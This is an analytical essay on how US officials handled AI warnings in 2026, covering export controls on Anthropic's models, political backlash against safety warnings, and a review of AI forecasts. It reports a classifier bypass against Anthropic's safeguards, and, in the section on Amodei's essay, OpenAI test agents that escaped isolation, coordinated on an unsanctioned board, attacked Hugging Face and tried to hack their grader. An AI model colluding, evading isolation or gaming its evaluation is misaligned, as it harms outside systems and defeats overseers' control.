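Officials could check Amazon's report. The NSA could examine it within a day, and other engineers could repeat the experiment. The report concerned a product already on sale, so nobody had to agree on what AGI is or when it would arrive. It also fell within officials' existing jobs, whereas no department is responsible for judging when AI might match a Nobel Prize winner. Bessent worried about attacks on the financial system, and Lutnick ran export controls.

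Both warnings also come close to being statements against the companies' own interests. Amazon risked damaging a company it partly owned, and Anthropic had given up sales in April by holding Mythos back, although Anthropic's warning also advertised how capable its model was.

But Amazon's experiment proved little. When Anthropic repeated it, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it concluded that Amazon's technique had only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, according to the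 Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026).

Testers eventually find a way round the safeguards on almost any model. Suppose they would find a bypass like Amazon's 95% of the time if Fable's safeguards had a dangerous hole, and 80% of the time if they had only harmless ones. An official who put the chance of a dangerous hole at 10% should raise it only to about 12% after seeing the bypass. Checking whether weaker models could do the same thing was a much better test. Anthropic raised this comparison on the 12 June calls, but officials were hearing it from the company they were about to restrict.

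It is unclear how much testing the government itself did before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable, or if the centre formed its view after the order.

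Anthropic's own warnings probably made officials quicker to assume the worst. They had heard Amodei compare AI's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled when he would not withdraw a model with a known weakness. So the administration took Anthropic's description of an existing model very seriously, even though it gave little weight to the company's forecasts.

The legal power available to officials also shaped what they did. Export controls apply to foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The order protected against that only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. The order also cut off allies. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

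### Was it about the quarrel with Anthropic?

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to a US business. The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The administration also told every federal agency to stop using them. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

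Kahn (2026) reports in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* that, during the dispute, President Trump called the company "leftwing nut jobs" and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". Some of the complaints in June were also personal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be a change of attitude. Officials also objected that the outside expert Anthropic had chosen to review Amazon's report was a "radical Democrat".

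David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, supported the order and denied that the Pentagon dispute had played any part. He would probably have denied it either way, so the administration's actions are better evidence. Bessent warned the banks about Mythos only a month after the Pentagon's designation, which would have been an odd way to punish Anthropic. Officials then let Anthropic release Fable. They lifted the controls after 18 days, but the Pentagon dispute continued. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael was still ruling out Anthropic's return (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

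OpenAI's treatment is also evidence against the idea that the government blocked Anthropic's models simply because of a grudge. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, even though its president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to a political fund supporting Trump. Kahn stresses that OpenAI still had a much easier time than Anthropic. But the quarrel is not the only possible reason for the difference, because OpenAI agreed to a request before its release, while Amodei declined to withdraw a model that was already public.

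Suspicion of China may explain the block better than the Pentagon dispute does. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm officials suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Anthropic said the White House did not mention Chinese access in the talks about Fable.

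This would explain why Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, which has little to do with a bypass that anyone could use. It would also mean that Amazon's report determined the timing of a decision some officials already wanted, and that Mythos itself was the demonstration that mattered most. Distrust of Anthropic probably made the order harsher and more hurried, but the evidence that it caused the order is weak.

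### How much time there was

A government that waits for a demonstration has only the time between the demonstration and the harm in which to respond. The dates from this case show how short that can be:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast to the White House, March 2025 | Announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | 13 months |
| Announcement of Mythos | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | About nine weeks |
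| Public release of Fable 5 | Jassy's warning to Bessent, 11 June | Two days |
| Jassy's warning | Both models offline, 12 June | About a day |

Fable was public for a little over three days. If Amazon's bypass had unlocked everything Mythos could do, attackers could have used it throughout that time, and even an order issued within a day of the warning would have come late. On 12 June, Anthropic said it had received no reports of a bypass that led to a harmful result, so the order is not known to have come too late to prevent an attack.

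The nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos were more useful because companies could repair their software, but they had that time only because Anthropic had held the model back. Competitors would not have given the government much more time. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, a model as capable as Mythos would have become available for anyone to download sometime between August and November 2026, and export licences cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

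Nine weeks is long enough to warn banks and patch important systems, but too short to pass a law or start a defence programme. Officials could have treated Anthropic's March 2025 cybersecurity warning as a reason to prepare, and spent the 13 months before Mythos working with Congress on a legal process for blocking unsafe models. A law like that would have been just as useful if the capability had arrived in 2029. Anthropic said in June that it wanted such a process, and Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

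When a government relies on demonstrations, its response depends on the facts, since officials would have had no reason to restrict a model that could not hack. But Amazon's report contained no evidence about when powerful AI would arrive, so officials would have issued the same order in June 2026 whether it was due in 2027 or 2047.

Some of the most important demonstrations may also happen where officials can't see them. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, they started from OpenAI's test environment, which a limit on foreign customers would not have affected. A model that could automate AI research would probably do so first inside its lab, where outside companies like Amazon couldn't test it.

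## The backlash against safety warnings in Washington

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, he cited the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Two days later, President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". In June, his administration had forced Anthropic's newest models offline over a much smaller demonstration. But Amodei was now asking for limits on the whole industry, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had spent almost a year telling people to distrust anyone who asked for such limits.

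### The charge of regulatory capture

In August 2025 Sacks argued that AI models showed no sign of a fast takeoff. In October, after Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems that labs were building, Sacks turned to the company's motives, writing on X that it was using fear-mongering as a strategy for regulatory capture. A company captures regulation when it bends the rules to its own benefit, for example by winning requirements that it can afford and its rivals can't. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state AI laws that he thought was damaging start-ups.

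Anthropic did support some of those laws. It endorsed California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But most of the law's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few start-ups have to meet them. Shakeel Hashim also complained in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* (January 2026) that Anthropic had watered down bills in the past. A company can weaken a bill to suit itself, but this history makes it less likely that Anthropic wanted strict rules in order to crush smaller rivals.

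Anthropic's lobbying is documented, but Sacks inferred its motive. He reasoned that because the company might benefit from regulation, it must have issued its warnings to get it.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a movement, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to manufacture Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI rules or a halt to development. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a small circle of donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. All four have given to causes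 linked to effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes.

Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor in Weiss-Blatt's account. It didn't deny the donations, and told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks. Two of the donors, Tallinn and FTX, were early investors in Anthropic. But the $1 billion is Weiss-Blatt's total for efforts to study or reduce existential risk, not the budget of a publicity campaign. It includes technical research, some of it at universities and AI companies.

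Sacks had much less evidence that this money had changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology their government promotes. If the donors had created American distrust, we would expect Americans to share the donors' main worry. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses instead.

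Shared funding is a good reason not to count 100 groups with the same donor as 100 independent opinions, but as Adelstein also pointed out, it isn't evidence that their opinion is wrong.

Amodei also criticized the movement. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. They had used language that reminded him of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash had been inevitable. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that by September, Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei himself the face of "doomerism".

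### Amodei's essay and the July break-in

Several lab employees spoke out in the week before Amodei's September essay. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. When a reporter asked Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about extinction, he said he had none and that he worried about losing the AI race.

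Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

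METR investigated the July attack and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Amodei described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. In METR's more mundane account, the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Agents with that aim might have little reason to hold on to the internet once they had their answer, but they could do a lot of damage while looking for it.

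The break-in is strong evidence that large groups of agents will sometimes cooperate to attack outsiders without anyone telling them to, but it is much weaker evidence for Amodei's dates. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow almost threefold in six months and eightfold in twelve. Nobody knows whether a swarm would need three times or a hundred times the ability of July's agents to take over the internet, and defenders will have better AI too.

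Amodei's forecast is narrower than a prediction of AGI and has a deadline of September 2027. But he predicted what a swarm could do, so only a disaster or a very realistic test would confirm it. If nothing happens by then, he may have been wrong, or the labs may have fixed the problem in time.

He proposed three steps. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for a slowdown and that Elon Musk responded favourably.

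### Why would an industry ask for ruinous rules?

Trump answered in a series of social media posts on 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when any industry's leaders had called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

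Trump meant this as a criticism of the executives' business sense, but it could also be a reason to believe them. If the rules would ruin the labs, their leaders would be unlikely to ask for them unless they thought the danger was real.

Critics who allege regulatory capture avoid that conclusion by denying that the rules would hurt Anthropic. But this contradicts the other accusation, since the same rules can't both enrich Anthropic and bankrupt it. A listener who switches between the two can dismiss any proposal by calling mild rules self-serving and harsh ones absurd.

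Trump's question also has a historical answer. Companies sometimes ask for rules, and they often expect to do well under them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation. Its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applied that suspicion to Amodei's plan. Karpf thought Amodei was sincere but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. In Karpf's view, Anthropic was already winning the AI race, and Amodei wanted the government to impose on its rivals the testing and auditing practices it had already adopted. Amodei's essay partly supports this criticism. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes his proposal much less of a statement against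 interest.

Amodei's call for rules is much weaker evidence for his warning when officials don't know whether the rules would hurt Anthropic. An official might give the warning a 10% chance of being right. If the official is sure the rules would hurt Anthropic, they might expect the company to ask for them 40% of the time if the warning were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. Amodei's call would then raise the official's belief to 47%. If the rules would clearly help Anthropic, the figures might be 80% and 70%, and belief would rise only to 11%. An official who thinks the two cases equally likely should average the figures, getting 60% and 37.5%, and end at about 15%. These numbers are illustrative, but belief rises slightly even when the rules would clearly help Anthropic, so none of the cases supports calling the warning a hoax.

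The labs had also given up very little when Amodei wrote. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The company's leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic believes it. Lawyers have good reason to include it, because investors can sue over a risk that a company failed to disclose, but rarely over one that it exaggerated. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which sounds like a bigger sacrifice, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same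 time.

Support from rival labs is some evidence against the capture theory. Rules that locked in Anthropic's lead should have hurt OpenAI and Musk's company, yet Altman and Musk backed the idea. The labs could all still gain from limits on newcomers or on models that anyone can download. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a motive of that kind when, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), they called the wave of warnings a possible coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI.

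Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than any of the chief executives' statements, because someone who had left the industry would not obviously benefit from new regulation. But the resignation shows only that one well-placed researcher was afraid. At a lab with thousands of employees, a few will probably resign over safety whether or not its models are close to being dangerous.

### "Well, then they should slow down"

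Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different argument in an Axios interview published on 3 October, saying that the people at the labs had to accept responsibility for the risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). When the interviewer raised the executives' calls for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

Bessent was inferring what people believe from how they act. Someone who says a bridge is about to collapse and then drives across it probably doesn't believe the warning. In January, Hashim had made a related criticism of Amodei, who expected powerful AI in one or two years but wanted to start with transparency laws. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass such a law. Hashim thought such timid proposals made it easy to dismiss the warnings as hype.

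The labs reply that no company can slow AI down alone. A simple game shows why. The numbers are the value of each outcome to one lab, including its fear of a disaster:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The lab races | 4 | 1 |

Each lab is one point better off racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each. In this game, a lab that sincerely fears a disaster behaves like one that doesn't, so its racing isn't evidence of what it believes.

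The real labs are in this position only if slowing down alone would achieve little. If the second-placed lab is two months behind the leader and only the leader stops for a year, more capable AI would arrive about two months later than it otherwise would. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but no single lab could delay AI that long by itself.

Labs also may not be free to slow down together. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit output, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support. Altman said the labs needed the government's help with international coordination. Bessent left the problem to the companies, although only governments could remove these obstacles.

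He also used the labs' own reasoning to explain why the country shouldn't slow down, telling Axios, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." If a government can race China and still take AI's risks seriously, a lab can do the same while racing OpenAI. Trump had put the American lead at about a year, which would allow a joint slowdown at the low end of what Amodei wanted. But Bessent warned that Chinese models could be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, and a smaller lead would leave less room for a slowdown.

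Bessent's argument is much stronger when it concerns precautions inside a lab. OpenAI didn't need an agreement with anyone to contain its test agents. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. A company that ignores easy precautions gives outsiders good reason to doubt that its leaders are as frightened as they claim.

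The labs did take some steps on their own. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack, and by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. His proposal went well beyond the transparency laws that Hashim had criticised. Amodei still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in April gives this claim some support, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up.

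### Complaints from both parties

Lab leaders had few defenders in either party by late October. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that legislators and their staff wanted AI executives to stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. Republican Senator John Curtis said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with everyday Americans. Another Republican, Bernie Moreno, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Among Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna said the public couldn't trust billionaires to make decisions about its safety, and Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money.

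These politicians distrusted the same executives but drew different conclusions. Moreno wanted Amodei to stop alarming people. Khanna's distrust is a reason to regulate the labs more, because a government that can't trust what they say has to check their work itself.

Karpf reached a similar conclusion about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside a bank because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who depends on Anthropic's permission has no such power, and may hope for a much better-paid job at the company. This criticism is an argument for government inspectors, and it doesn't depend on when AI will become dangerous.

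Officials' more specific grievance was that Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished reviewing the incidents. If the official is right, the company understated the problems with its models, which should make the government more sceptical of its reassurances rather than its warnings.

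Imagining that someone else had made a forecast can help separate criticism of the forecast from criticism of its advocates. If a retired scientist with no shares in a lab had written Amodei's essay, critics could not complain about his lobbying, his share sale or his late disclosure, but they could still doubt that agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Geoffrey Hinton comes close to fitting that description. Constantin reports that in a BBC interview in September, Hinton called a one-in-ten risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years "not unreasonable". His estimate doesn't confirm Amodei's dates, but it can't be part of a plan to win favourable rules for Anthropic.

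Trump's posts failed this test most clearly. He suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called another hoax. Basu noted that Trump put AI warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. None of this concerns what AI agents can do. Trump offered no evidence that the warnings about AI were false, although someone who was wrong about one danger may deserve less trust about the next.

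Hostility was only one obstacle in Washington. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), another Associated Press story, notes that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards over three years, with little result. Asked about AI legislation, Republican Senator Rick Scott pointed out that Congress hadn't even passed a budget. Some of Trump's allies did take the danger seriously. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Steve Bannon was due to speak at the same AI conference as Bernie Sanders.

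### The turn of October and November

The administration became less hostile within weeks of Trump's "hoax" posts. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei went from the target of a smear campaign to a guest at a private White House dinner with Trump. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

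On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said it would consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, but *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that he hadn't said what powers it would have. A few days before the announcement, he had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, so the new term covers even a chatbot on a public website. The force's name is therefore not a sign that he expected superintelligence soon.

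In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Later that month he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

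The change is smaller than it looks, because Trump had been open to guardrails before. In May he said that he and Xi had discussed working together on them, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article for a group that supports him. On 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, he warned against slowing AI down but said he wasn't against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). His administration was also inconsistent about China. After Xi's visit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Around the end of the month, Trump said he didn't want an AI safety deal with China, but a few days later Bessent was still planning to propose an incident warning system.

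Several things may have caused the softer tone. Basu described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Public opinion was also turning against the industry, and in one poll a majority of Americans called AI bad for society. The midterm elections on 3 November gave Republicans a reason to respond, although Trump made his remark about guardrails after the vote. He had also met Altman and Amodei, and he needed something to discuss with Xi. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a split inside the administration over reining in AI, which would help explain the mixed messages.

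The accord also let Trump show that he was doing something about safety without passing a law or slowing any company down. Each of these explanations could be true even if he had not changed his mind about how soon AI will become dangerous, and he gave no date in his reported statements from the autumn.

### Would a correct warning have fared better?

The accusations of capture and conspiracy depended on Anthropic's preparations to sell shares, on which donors funded which groups, and on the elections being seven weeks away, not on what AI agents could do. Trump could therefore have written the same posts on 14 September even if Amodei's warning had been right in every detail.

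Safety failures are different, because officials would have had fewer to respond to if the models had been harmless. But a government that waits for failures may act too late. Democratic Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and if Amodei is right, that moment could be the loss of the internet.

The hostility could also make later evidence harder to interpret. If a lab stopped issuing warnings, officials would normally have good reason to relax. But suppose that, under political pressure, labs stay quiet 50% of the time when the danger is real and 65% of the time when it isn't. Officials who had put the probability of danger at 10% would then lower it only to about 8% when the labs were silent, because they couldn't tell whether the labs had stopped worrying or had learned to keep quiet.

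## How the forecasts made since 2025 have turned out

Officials who distrust a lab leader's motives can still check whether the leader's earlier predictions came true. By December 2026, enough deadlines had passed to judge the forecasts roughly. Most forecasters outside the labs had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Lab leaders tended to name dates that were somewhat too early, and their least accurate predictions were about how quickly AI would change other people's work.

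### Ten predictions and their outcomes

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote the fullest review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It compares his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of events. A forum post, *2025 in AI predictions*, marks many of that year's predictions true or false. The table draws on both, and on outcomes from the earlier cases.

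Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting world affairs. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (survey median) | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | AI solved one in September 2026: far too slow |
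| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | About 40% in September 2025: too early |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | No public model has met the definition: still open |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion: too low |
| Ursula von der Leyen, May 2025 | AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 | Arguably true, but too vague to score |
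| Miles Brundage, AI policy researcher, 2025 | AI that could cause a disaster costing billions, or hundreds of lives, arrives in 2025 | No strong sign of it: probably too early |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI announced one on 6 September, by its own measurements: on time |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July: too low |
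| Most forecasters on an expert panel | Models complete three-hour tasks four times in five by the end of 2026, on METR's measure | Reached in April: too slow |
| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | Models score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September: too slow |

Amodei's prediction about code is the clearest miss by a lab leader. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, scored it as a miss, along with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts and judged only one correct, the forecast that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

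The deadline in Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is still a few months away. AI has solved mathematics problems that the best human researchers could not, but Anthropic's definition covers most disciplines, and no public model has shown Nobel-level ability in subjects where answers are hard to check. Unless an unreleased model is much better, the forecast was probably too early.

### Todd's review

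Todd scored two sets of his own forecasts. The first was from a March 2025 article that described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Todd judged about three of its predictions on track and three or four too slow. The second was five formal forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In three cases the outcome fell within the range Todd had given or was on course to, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

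Of the groups Todd compared, superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb was that when a leader predicted something within six months, allowing six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

The largest errors were on benchmarks. Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but he didn't expect models to score 97% until 2030, and they had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

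Two mistakes explain much of this. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months will predict 10% two years after the first test, but the score will reach 32% if it keeps doubling.

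Todd has a stake in the finding that sceptics underestimated the pace of progress, because his 2025 article argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and many readers accused him of believing company hype. But he reported his own worst errors, including his estimate of a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. The benchmark scores and revenue figures don't depend on his opinion.

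A reader's comment on that article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, offers the sceptics' best advice, which is to treat chief executives' statements as weak evidence because of their incentives and look instead to AI experts and superforecasters, whose median date for AGI in one survey was 2081. The reader was right about the incentives, but on the shorter-range questions that Todd could score, an official who followed this advice would have made larger errors than one who believed the chief executives and allowed for some delay.

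### The Forecasting Research Institute's evidence

Superforecasters were cautious about AI well before 2025. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Neither date has arrived, so those forecasts could still prove reasonable.

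Superforecasters have done better at predicting AI's progress in forecasting itself. In early 2026, FRI asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, FRI had found that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but the article abandons that view.

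In a summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The lead was far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The bots have drawn level with the professionals but have not beaten them, so the panel's forecasts remain unresolved. Even the group that expected the fastest progress in this area may have underestimated it.

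AI researchers made the largest error in the table when they forecast progress in mathematics. More than 1,000 of them, all with papers at leading conferences, answered the December 2024 survey. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the advances of 2026. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt's ties to the industry would have been a poor reason to ignore him.

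### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after, and it falls later than the most likely year when the forecaster thinks a long delay is possible.

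Progress during 2025 gave governments some reason to wait longer. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, which might have meant models completing eight-hour tasks by then. GPT-5 could complete tasks of a little over two hours. By the end of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was late 2029, compared with around the start of 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario.

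In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. They scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 50% means AI progressed half as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall pace was about 65%, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, but the median was 84% when they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping predictions by category. In July, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

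Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened the group's timelines slightly further.

The November update was a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, which had found AI advancing about twice as fast as before and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. They took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (roughly two to the power of 0.8). That speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

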